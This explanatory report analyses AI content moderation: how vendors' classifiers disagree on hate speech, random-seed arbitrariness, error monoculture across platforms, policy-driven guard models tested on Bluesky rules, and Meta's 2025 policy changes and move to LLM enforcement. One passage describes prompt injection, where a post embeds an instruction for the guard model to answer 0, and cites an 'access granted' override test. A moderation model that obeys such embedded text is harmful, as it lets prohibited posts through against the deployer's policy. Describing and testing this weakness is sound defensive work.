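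The average score for all hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. But the scales aren't comparable, because Perspective predicts what share of readers would object, whereas the LLMs were simply asked for a rating. Fasching and Lelkes also worked out from the two moderation services' verdicts that OpenAI's flags sentences scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 is a violation only under OpenAI's.

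It is safer to compare how each system treats two groups, since both scores are then on the same scale. These are the average scores for identical hateful sentences about "Christians" and "woke people":

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
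| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

OpenAI's service distinguishes sharply between the two groups, while Mistral's hardly does. Both approaches are defensible. Rules against hate speech usually protect religion and often leave out political opinion, because people need to be able to attack one another's politics. But a call to hurt people is just as dangerous when the victims are "woke". A site that switches between these services changes its policy on this question, perhaps without anyone there having discussed it. GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service also differ a good deal, so customers can't infer a product's values from the supplier's name alone.

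The systems also disagreed about praise. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's scores as false positives because the sentences insult nobody. A site that bans praise for violent racist groups would count OpenAI's low scores as misses.

Scores diverged similarly for sentences that combined praise with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's moderation service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. OpenAI's approach would flag fewer people who use a reclaimed slur among friends, but it would also miss more people who use a compliment as cover for a slur.

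Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, to see what each model would do by default. A customer can write a definition into the prompt, which should remove some of the disagreement. The study's template sentences also lack the context and coded language of real posts. Stronger LLMs have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are better treated as evidence that suppliers' defaults can differ widely on the same text than as a guide to any product now on sale.

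### A verdict that depends on the random seed

Two classifiers can also produce different results when the same people build them from the same data. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed determines those choices. Changing the seed produces a slightly different classifier. The two classifiers are often equally accurate overall but classify some of the same posts differently, which is called predictive multiplicity.

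To measure how much a classifier's decisions depend on its random seed, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained 40 copies of a toxicity classifier that differed only in the seed. They discarded five that performed worse than a published version of the model. For 34.2% of the test posts, the remaining 35 copies did not all give the same classification. In a second family of classifiers, trained on Jigsaw's data, 16 copies disagreed on 23.9%.

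A post counts as disputed if even one of the 35 copies classifies it differently from the rest. The figures therefore don't mean that a third of verdicts are coin tosses, although Gomez and colleagues do compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin. On a typical disputed post, about five copies differed from the other 30. If a company replaced one copy with another at random, only about 8% of verdicts would change in the first family and 7% in the second. The share of disputed posts also depends on how many copies the researchers trained, because an extra copy can add disputed posts but can't remove any.

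The classifiers were small, older models, and the datasets were hard. On three of the four main datasets, the published model used as the benchmark was right only 58% to 68% of the time, and models that are close to guessing will contradict one another more often. On the fourth, where the benchmark model was right 83% of the time, the classifiers still disagreed on 28.6% of posts. Current LLMs would need to be tested before these percentages could be applied to them.

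The conflicts were more common for some subjects. In the first family, 35% of posts targeting LGBTQ people got conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of those targeting women or men. In the second, posts about race got them more than twice as often as posts about women or men. Gomez and colleagues call this discrimination, because people are entitled to the same rule-based treatment whatever the subject. Even if the difference arises because some subjects are harder to judge, the people who discuss those subjects still bear more of the uncertainty.

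The difficulty of the posts also explains only part of the disagreement. The copies disagreed more on posts that had divided the human annotators, but they also disagreed on posts where every annotator had given the same answer, and there the uncertainty came from the software.

Gomez and colleagues argue that such verdicts violate a principle of human rights law, which allows restrictions on speech only under clear rules and for good reason. They acknowledge that this law mainly binds states. A company could also argue that a trained classifier applies the same standard to everybody, and that human reviewers disagree about borderline posts too. But a reviewer can usually give a reason for her verdict, and a user can dispute it. Nobody can tell that a post came down because of the seed unless someone trains other copies of the classifier and compares their verdicts.

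A company could train several copies and follow the majority, which would make verdicts depend less on one seed. It could also send posts the copies disagree on to a human reviewer. With the first family, reviewers would see about a third of the posts in these difficult datasets, though a smaller set of copies would disagree on fewer.

### When every platform makes the same mistake

When moderation services disagree, a writer whose post is rejected by one site at least has a chance of publishing it on another. The opposite worry is monoculture, in which many services rely on the same or very similar models and make the same errors.

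The best-known theoretical result comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own judges or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's judges. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the best remaining person on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. It can do better with its own judges, because an independent ranking can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

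Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions and at some levels of accuracy, each of two firms does better with a shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both relied on their own judges. A shared algorithm can therefore make decisions worse on average even when nothing unusual goes wrong. The size of the loss depends on the model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

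The theorem doesn't apply to moderation, because platforms don't compete for a limited supply of posts; two sites can publish the same comment. The more relevant harm, which Kleinberg and Raghavan mention but set aside, is that a shared algorithm can exclude the same person everywhere.

The moral argument about this harm doesn't depend on arbitrary decisions being wrong in themselves. An employer who rejects applicants for a silly reason mostly hurts his own business, and the applicants can apply elsewhere. But if every employer adopts the same rule, some people can't find work at all, and a silly rule can't justify so large a harm. How much this matters depends on how complete the exclusion is and how important the thing people lose is. Being unable to discuss one's own life on any large platform is much worse than losing one comment.

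The number of acceptable posts blocked on every platform depends heavily on whether the platforms make the same errors. Suppose five platforms each wrongly block 10% of acceptable posts, and a million acceptable posts go to all five. If the platforms' errors are independent, the chance that all five block a given post is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about 10 posts are blocked everywhere. If the platforms share one classifier and one threshold, they all block the same 100,000 posts.

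| Number of platforms that block the post | Posts, with independent errors | Posts, with one shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590,490 | 900,000 |
| One | 328,050 | 0 |
| Two | 72,900 | 0 |
| Three | 8,100 | 0 |
| Four | 450 | 0 |
| All five | 10 | 100,000 |

The platforms make 500,000 wrongful blocks in both cases. If their errors are independent, about 410,000 posts are blocked at least once, but almost all of those still appear on some platform. If they share a classifier, 100,000 posts are blocked on every platform and the other 900,000 are never blocked. A company's average error rate is 10% either way, so readers couldn't tell the two cases apart from that figure alone.

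Both columns simplify the real world, because platforms that share a classifier can choose different thresholds, which can reduce a monopoly's effects. If the five platforms wrongly blocked 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18% of acceptable posts, the average would still be 10%, but only the 2% that scored above the highest threshold, or 20,000 posts, would be blocked by all five.

Using separate suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Suppose the five platforms use different classifiers that share one flaw, such as a tendency to flag the word "gay", and that this flaw causes half of each classifier's wrongful blocks. All five would then wrongly block about 50,000 of the same posts. That is far closer to the result for one shared classifier than to the ten posts expected if errors were independent.

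### How independent the errors are

The calculation requires the rate at which all the commercial services wrongly flag the same post, but no study in this comparison measured it. Research on LLMs in other tasks gives some idea. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

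This measure doesn't fit moderation well. A classifier can only flag or allow a post, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a post always agree. It matters more how often they are wrong about the same posts. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. They simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

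Some of those applicants were presumably a bad match for the job, and good judges would have rejected them everywhere too, so the 20% is not a count of shared mistakes. But it shows that using many different models can leave far more people without an alternative than we would expect if the models' errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that a difference in company or design is weak evidence that two models will fail on different occasions.

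A good objection to such findings is that models may give the same wrong answers because the questions are hard, just as two students can both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

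But allowing for difficulty can also hide monoculture. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models seemed to make independent errors. The method had no outside standard of difficulty, so it treated whatever these models got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, the correlation among the OpenAI models' errors reappeared. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on the choice of comparison.

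Someone whose post no platform will publish is affected the same way whether the classifiers share a flaw or the post is hard to judge, but the remedy differs. If the classifiers learned the same error from similar data, a supplier with different data could avoid it. If the post is hard for any current model, more suppliers won't help, but better models or human reviewers might. The results on "gay" and "Muslim" point to the first explanation, since most people have no trouble judging a sentence like "Being gay is great."

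### No market figures

How close moderation is to a monoculture also depends on how many sites use each product, but Hartmann and colleagues state that no systematic research exists on how often customers use the commercial services. They chose their five services because the names kept coming up and because of the services' role on many platforms.

The available figures measure different things. Perspective's 500 million daily requests don't show how many sites used it, because a single comment can generate several requests and researchers sent many of them. OpenAI's service filtered conversations for more than 200 million weekly users in 2024, but those users were on OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. Neither figure measures market share. The largest social networks also judge posts with their own systems, so even complete sales figures would leave out much of what people post.

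The five services in the audit came from four companies. This shows how few suppliers researchers think of, but it doesn't prove that smaller suppliers have few customers. The claim that a handful of companies decide what people may say is therefore well supported for the big platforms, where one company's rules cover billions of users, but much less certain for the many smaller sites that buy a moderation service.

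European law may not fill the gap soon. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this doesn't extend to a separate supplier such as Jigsaw. A useful disclosure would include the supplier a site uses, the version and the threshold. Researchers could then test the same posts with each site's settings and count how many fail under all of them.

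### Which worry is worse

Complaints about disagreement between classifiers and complaints about monoculture conflict less than they seem to, because it matters what the classifiers disagree about. A supplier that fixes one problem doesn't necessarily make the other worse.

Sites should be free to set different rules on contested questions. If one forum protects political groups from insults and another doesn't, people can choose between them, provided the forums state their rules. OpenAI and Mistral treat "woke people" differently, which would be harmless if customers knew this and had picked their supplier for that reason. Otherwise the vendor has made the choice for them, and users see only that one site bans a joke that another allows.

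Disagreement from a random seed has no such value, since no one wanted either verdict. It does spread the errors around, so some people have proposed choosing at random among equally good models for each decision. In hiring, this would stop the same applicants from losing every time. In moderation, it would let a spammer repost an advertisement until a lenient model accepted it, and two people who wrote the same sentence could get different verdicts on the same site. Most users would probably find that less fair than a consistent mistake they could appeal.

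Agreement among classifiers is welcome when nearly everyone accepts the verdict, as with a plain threat to kill someone, but it does the most damage when they share a mistake that harms the same people every time. In the 2024 audit, the services differed widely on comments that annotators had labeled unanimously, yet they shared a bias against harmless uses of "gay". Buyers therefore got some of the disadvantages of both disagreement and monoculture.

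A site could reduce wrongful blocks by sending appeals to a classifier from a second supplier. If each classifier wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable posts and their errors are independent, only 1% of acceptable posts would stay blocked after everyone appealed. If half of each classifier's errors come from a shared flaw, 5.3% would stay blocked, and the people affected by the flaw would gain nothing from appealing. The second classifier would also restore some posts that do break the rules. Before paying for one, the site should test it on posts that the first classifier wrongly blocked, because its overall accuracy won't show whether it makes the same mistakes.

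## Guard models that take a written policy

A company that dislikes every supplier's definition of hate speech can now write its own and give it to a guard model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that older classifiers learn only from labelled examples and are never given the policy, so a company has to retrain them when the rules change. A guard model receives the policy along with each post, so a new rule can apply to the next post.

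### Who writes the categories

OpenAI offers both kinds. Its free moderation service, the moderation endpoint, has thirteen fixed categories. OpenAI's customer guide, *Moderation*, defines "hate" as covering race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Customers can't add political groups to the "hate" category. They can set their own thresholds, but OpenAI warns that these may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the model.

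So far the model may have changed less than the warning suggests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes a model from September 2024. It also shows how much work it takes to correct a classifier through examples. To make an earlier version less biased about demographic groups, OpenAI generated 69,000 sentences in which the same insult applied either to a group, such as Latinos, or to an object, such as a black blanket. This improved the detection of hateful content but reduced the bias only "to some degree".

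Meta's Llama Guard comes with a ready-made list of hazards. Meta trained the model on a standard set from the non-profit MLCommons, according to the company's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each prompt includes a list of 14 hazards, and the model answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. One hazard is abuse of a code interpreter, which matters for a chatbot that runs programs but not for a newspaper's comments. A site or company that uses the model can substitute its own list, but Meta didn't train the model on that list.

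Google's ShieldGemma comes in three sizes for text and one for images. Google trained it to recognise certain key harms, but says the image version takes a policy in its prompt and returns the probability that the image violates it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in list of harms, so the deployer supplies the policy. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements under a given policy.

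| Model | Who writes the categories | Who can edit them | Are the weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | MLCommons, adopted by Meta | The deployer, with mixed results | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | Google for training, the deployer in the prompt | The deployer | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The deployer | The deployer | Yes |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the same version, even if the supplier changes or withdraws the model. Deployers have to run gpt-oss-safeguard from downloaded weights, since OpenAI doesn't offer it through its own online service.

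Newer guard models, such as Mistral's Shieldstral (2026), also accept custom policies. labindex's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* lists this as a new feature of NVIDIA's latest model, which the company built on Google's Gemma 3. ShieldGemma 2 belongs to the same family. Two sites could therefore write different policies and choose different suppliers, but still have closely related models interpret their rules.

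### One post, two policies

Suppose a woman posts, "Three of us dykes in one small car, and nobody brought a map." A site has two draft policies. Policy A is to flag any post containing a slur for a protected group, unless the post quotes the slur to report or criticise it. Policy B also exempts writers who use a slur for their own group without hostility.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how to set this up. The site's software puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the deployer's instructions, and puts the post in the user message. The policy should contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples near the boundary, and should specify the form of the answer, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable post. The model first writes out its reasoning and then the answer. If it follows the text, the steps are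 these:

| Step | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post contain a slur for a protected group? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it quote the slur to report or criticise it? | No | No |
| Does the writer belong to the group and use the word without hostility? | No such exception | Yes: she writes "us" and is joking |
| Verdict | 1 | 0 |

The software reads the digit and publishes the post, hides it or sends it to a human reviewer. With the moderation endpoint, the site would get a score for each category but couldn't add the exception. It could only raise its threshold for hate, which would also let through hostile posts with similar scores.

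Real models won't always get the third step right. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, even current guard models were mostly worse than native speakers at telling hateful from harmless sentences. The step is also harder if the post reads, "The dykes next door are having another party." The writer may be a lesbian who is looking forward to it or a neighbour who is complaining, and Policy B has no rule for which to assume.

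With the older classifiers, a site set the threshold according to how bad it considered each kind of mistake. A model that answers only 1 or 0 has no threshold to adjust, so the written policy has to include instructions for unclear cases. OpenAI's sample spam policy tells the model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, which favours the person who posted. If a site's policy has no such instruction, the model's default behaviour determines how much doubt is enough to keep it from flagging a post.

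A post becomes part of the prompt, so its writer could include an instruction to answer 0. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a related test, in which a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so it doesn't show how often such a trick would work in moderation.

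### Bluesky's rules, in words and in examples

The worked example suggests that the deployer's policy now supplies the values, since one clause reversed the verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a September 2026 study of Bluesky's policy, is a more demanding test. It compares giving a general-purpose model a platform's rules with showing it the platform's past decisions.

The researchers collected four sets of about 1,000 posts from Bluesky. The first was random. The second contained posts that Bluesky had labelled as, for example, "porn", "threat" or "rude", and the third contained unlabelled posts that closely resembled those. The fourth came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. Two researchers judged every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They counted a post as "unsafe" if it needed a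 label, although Bluesky allows much of what it labels. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 84% of the labelled posts, 35% of the similar unlabelled posts and none of the organisations' posts.

The written policy had three parts: short definitions of the labels (242 words), the community guidelines with the reasons for the rules (1,574 words) and detailed rules (1,198 words). The models received the definitions alone, the definitions with one of the other parts, or all three. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers based the detailed rules largely on documentation from Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. They had an LLM, Claude Sonnet, turn this material into policy points.

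In the other method, the models saw the label definitions, ten posts to which Bluesky had applied each label, and ten safe posts. These are the F1 scores on random posts with the full policy and with the best set of examples, which were the most typical posts for each label:

| System | Full written policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
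| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | – |

The two methods worked about equally well, but using examples made Gemma 4 more than six times slower and GPT-5.6 32 times as expensive. The examples may have been at a small disadvantage because they were Bluesky's decisions, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of those they checked.

Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so the models' scores differ by only a handful of posts. Bluesky's system scored low partly because it flags posts cautiously. It found 12% of the unsafe posts but flagged no acceptable ones, while nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were acceptable. A platform that mainly wants to avoid over-moderation might still prefer its own system.

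### What 95% stability means

The models' verdicts changed very little as the policy became more detailed. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict (flagged or not flagged) under all four versions on 95% of the random posts, and Qwen 3.5, another open-weight model, did so on 96%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the text of the policy hardly matters.

But almost all random posts are harmless, and a model that never flagged anything would be 100% stable. In the same test, the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. Suppose a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts when it has only the definitions, and only 40 of those 80 when it has the full policy. Its verdict stays the same on 96% of all the posts, but half of the posts it flagged under the definitions are no longer flagged. Gemma 4's results were probably close to this, since its precision and recall imply that it flagged about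 4% of random posts under the full policy.

The four versions also stated the same policy at different lengths, without contradicting one another. A model that already applies the ordinary meanings of "porn" and "threat" needs little further instruction to reach the same verdict as Bluesky in most cases. The stability therefore doesn't show whether a model would follow a policy that departs from common opinion. To test that, researchers would have to give models conflicting policies, such as A and B above, and count how often the verdict changes where the policies require different verdicts and stays the same where they don't.

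The study's closest test of this used Llama Guard 4. With its own hazard list, the model flagged 15.3% of the organisations' posts, all of which the researchers considered safe. Replacing that list with Bluesky's rules cut the figure to 4.5%, but Llama 4, the general model from which Meta made Llama Guard 4, flagged only 2.0% with Bluesky's rules. On random posts, Bluesky's rules raised Llama Guard's F1 from 0.14 to 0.24, still far below Llama 4's 0.44. Training on a fixed list seems to have left the model less able to follow a different one.

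Shieldstral did worse, although Mistral had trained it to accept different policies. Among the random posts, it found 96% of the unsafe ones but flagged 34% of the total. The researchers had to ask it ten questions about each post, one for each label, which gave it ten chances to flag a harmless post. It is also small, with 3 billion parameters compared with 24 billion for the general Mistral model that beat it.

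OpenAI's tests show that training can make a model better at following policies. The company gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

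### Two readings of one rule

Models given the same policy usually agreed. On the posts Bluesky had labelled, the agreement score between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and it was higher on the other sets. To see why the models sometimes differed, the researchers asked both to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict.

Gemma 4 left half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, and 40% were cited by neither model. The models didn't necessarily ignore those rules, since the posts in this test came from nine categories of harm, while the policy also deals with copyright, spam and people who return after a ban. The models also quoted rules after giving the verdict, so a quoted rule may justify a decision without having caused it. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

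The quotations are more informative where the two models disagreed. When they agreed, they cited each rule at very similar rates (a correlation of 0.82), but when they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. They often disagreed about whether a post was "rude" or needed no label. The policy defines rude content as crude or disrespectful language "without constructive purpose", and makes an exception for crude language that doesn't attack anyone. Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition and label the post, while Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the exception and leave it unlabelled. In another case, Gemma 4 labelled a crude sexual insult about Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it as rude.

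Two of the researchers then judged which model's decision was better. For sexual images that Gemma 4 labeled "sexual" and Qwen 3.5 labeled "porn", they preferred Gemma 4's label 89% of the time. When the models disagreed about rudeness, the two researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Some disagreements between the models are therefore mistakes that a better model could avoid, but others arise because the rule supports both readings.

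A platform that replaced Gemma 4 with Qwen 3.5 would change what counts as rude without changing its policy. Human reviewers also interpret vague rules differently, but a platform that uses one model applies that model's interpretation to every user. For reclaimed slurs, it matters that the researchers didn't check whether the models' interpretations put particular groups at a disadvantage, and that they showed the models each post without the conversation around it.

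A deployer can leave less room for interpretation by writing a more precise policy. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule wins when two conflict. Google cautions that ShieldGemma 2 is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the policy, and may be unpredictable when a case depends on nuance. More precise policies are also longer, and OpenAI's early testing suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words), although it can handle about 10,000. Bluesky's policy, as the researchers assembled it, has about 3,000 words and Meta's has 26,000. Someone who shortens such a policy has to choose which exceptions to drop. The September study found that more detail helped, but it tested other models.

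### Past decisions without the rules

A moderation model can interpret vague rules partly by looking at past decisions, much as courts look at earlier cases to interpret vague laws. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) measured how much past decisions add to written rules. It tested two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return only a choice, probability or score.

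One task was to decide which of Facebook's 41 hate speech rules a sentence broke, if any. Jev chose correctly for 29% of 3,302 sentences when it saw only the written rules, and for 52% when it also saw the five most similar sentences from a collection of earlier decisions. For Reddit comments judged under each community's own rules, adding earlier decisions raised Jev's accuracy by 12 points in six large communities and by 5 points in a broader test. With the rules alone, Jev was right 48% of the time in the broader test, slightly worse than a program that always answered "no rules broken". Earlier decisions raised Laya's accuracy by 9 points on Facebook's rules but barely changed it on Reddit's.

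In another version of the Facebook task, Mazzoni and Failla left out the text of the rules and replaced their names with arbitrary codes. They gave Jev only five similar sentences and the code for each decision, and it still chose correctly 52.5% of the time. That figure is somewhat generous, because Jev only had to choose among the rules in its five examples and "no rules broken". Even so, reproducing a platform's decisions is weak evidence that a model is applying the platform's written policy.

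They also tested Jev on the posts from the September study, with text descriptions in place of images. Without any written policy or examples, Jev agreed with the researchers' judgements on 84% of posts. A program that called every post safe would have scored 70%. This supports the idea that much of a model's agreement with a policy comes from ordinary notions of harm it has already learned.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether similar examples help. In the September study, examples chosen for their similarity to the post worked worst, with false positive rates of 28.7% across ten models, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. The mix of examples may explain the difference. The September researchers supplied ten similar posts for each harmful label, so a harmless post came with far more harmful examples than harmless ones. Mazzoni and Failla supplied the five nearest posts regardless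 of the decision on each, so most of the examples for a harmless post could be harmless too.

A deployer who relies on past decisions gives up some of the advantage of a written policy, because users can read and dispute a rule, but platforms rarely publish the cases a model would draw on. Mazzoni and Failla warn that past decisions can also reproduce old inconsistencies and biases. If earlier moderators removed friendly uses of "dyke", those removals would count against the woman in the car, regardless of what Policy B allows.

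### Who uses the freedom to write

Being able to write a policy matters only if deployers do it. There seem to be no published figures on how many replace Llama Guard's default list of categories, but keeping it is easy because the software inserts it automatically. Operators who keep the list adopt categories from MLCommons and definitions they may never have read.

Writing a policy is also hard. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general aims into precise rules. It published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges, written with advice from groups such as the non-profit Common Sense Media. OpenAI calls them a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. A small forum with no policy staff may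 well use them unchanged, and OpenAI would then be deciding what the forum's teenage users can post.

That isn't necessarily bad for the forum. A policy prepared with outside advice is probably better than one a volunteer writes in an evening, and anyone can read it, object to a sentence and change it.

Cost also limits a site's freedom to apply its own policy. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels may still be more accurate. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower model to check against a policy, and it recommends that deployers do the same. A site that follows this advice applies its own policy only to the posts that the first classifier selects. If that classifier misses a veiled insult, the guard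 model never checks it, even if the site's policy clearly prohibits such insults.

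## Meta's rule changes and its move to AI enforcement

Meta writes its own content policy and runs its own classifiers, so it can change what people may post by rewriting a rule or by changing who or what applies it. In January 2025 it loosened its hate speech rules, and since March 2026 it has been giving LLMs work that human reviewers used to do.

### What the rewritten policy allows

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the public text of the policy, still forbids attacks on people for their race, religion, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity and several other characteristics. It still bans slurs, comparisons to vermin and Holocaust denial. The page also keeps a record of the January 2025 edits, of which these drew the most objections:

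| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling people mentally ill | Banned for every protected group | Banned, except "when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Keeping people out of places because of their sex or gender | Allowed for health and support groups | Also allowed for toilets, sports and some schools |
| Keeping people out of jobs | Banned | Users may argue for limits by gender in the military, police and teaching, and by sexual orientation on religious grounds |
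| Calling women household objects or transgender people "it" | Named as banned | No longer mentioned |
| Saying that a group doesn't exist | Named as banned | No longer mentioned |
| Writing "I hate" or "I despise" about a group | Named as banned | No longer mentioned, though a general ban on "expressions of contempt" remains |

In 2024, Meta's rules prohibited both "Gay people are mentally ill" and "Catholics are mentally ill". They now prohibit only the second. Meta justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". As written, the exception also allows users to call straight people mentally ill, but that accusation is much rarer.

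The deleted examples are harder to interpret because the lists were never complete, so removing an example doesn't necessarily mean that Meta now permits it. A human reviewer who worked under the old rules may infer that Meta wants such posts left up. An LLM given only the current text has no information about the deletion, and has to determine whether calling transgender people "it" falls under "subhumanity", which the policy still bans.

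The edits also changed whose posts Meta may remove when the intention is unclear. Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves only where their intention is clear, and otherwise "may remove" the post. Before 2025, it also required clear intention from people who cursed at a gender after a break-up or wanted a women-only support group. It dropped that requirement when it extended the exception for such speech to insults in debates about transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality. The rules therefore let Meta remove a lesbian's joke about "dykes" if her intention is unclear, but they contain no matching clause for someone who insults her in a political argument.

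Meta also searches less actively for some violations. It says it now focuses its proactive enforcement on illegal and very severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation and scams (Meta, 2026). Enforcement against less severe hateful posts therefore depends more on users reporting them. These reports can also be biased. On the neighbourhood platform that Lee and colleagues studied, users disproportionately flagged people who described experiencing racism.

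In the United States, Meta replaced its outside fact-checking programme with notes written by users. Fact-checking is a separate matter from hate speech, because a post can be false or hateful without being both.

### The arguments over the change

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), presented the changes in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* as a way to "get back to our roots around free expression". He complained that governments and established news media had pushed for more and more censorship.

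Free-speech advocates welcomed much of this. Inserra (2025), a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, praised Meta in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* for loosening policies that restricted "important social speech". FIRE, an American free-speech group, noted that the changes closely matched recommendations it had made in 2024.

Their case is strongest for the clauses on jobs, sports and toilets. Legislatures debate these questions, and a platform that forbids one position keeps some citizens out of the debate. Their case is weaker for the clause on mental illness, since a person can oppose any law on transgender rights without calling anyone insane. A defender could reply that some people sincerely regard homosexuality or a transgender identity as a disorder, and that a ban would require them to hide their main reason. But the policy doesn't make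 the same allowance for people who sincerely regard a religion as a form of madness.

EFF, the digital-rights group, took a position between the two camps. It supported more freedom of expression regardless of Meta's political motives, and pointed out that automated moderation had recently been "heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content". It hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not only to controversial topics in American politics.

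The American LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD responded on the day of the announcement with *Meta and Mark Zuckerberg Remove Long-Standing Anti-LGBTQ Hate Speech Policies*. GLAAD's president accused Meta of "giving the green light" to attacks on LGBTQ people, women and immigrants for profit. The group also objected to the word "transgenderism", which it regards as a term coined to suggest that being transgender is an ideology. In Britain, Galop (2025), a charity for LGBT+ people, asked the communications regulator Ofcom to act as soon as possible.

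GLAAD is right about the most serious change, the permission to call LGBTQ people mentally ill, but it overstates some of the others. It lists the ban on slurs among the deleted clauses, although the new text bans slurs in two places. Meta also kept the ban on calling a whole group thieves, but moved it from the more severe of the policy's two tiers to the less severe one.

### From contractors to language models

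Fourteen months later, in March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside companies, such as Accenture, that employed many of its human reviewers. It had long used human reviewers alongside classifiers. Meta said it would introduce new AI systems over several years, each only after it had consistently outperformed the current methods. People would still handle appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new systems are built on LLMs.

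In early tests, the systems caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had noticed. They also found twice as much sexual solicitation as the reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.

None of these results concerns hate speech. Whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names is a question of fact, and hardly anyone defends stealing passwords. Success at detecting impersonation and password theft is therefore weak evidence that AI can judge whether a joke is hateful when the answer depends on who is speaking.

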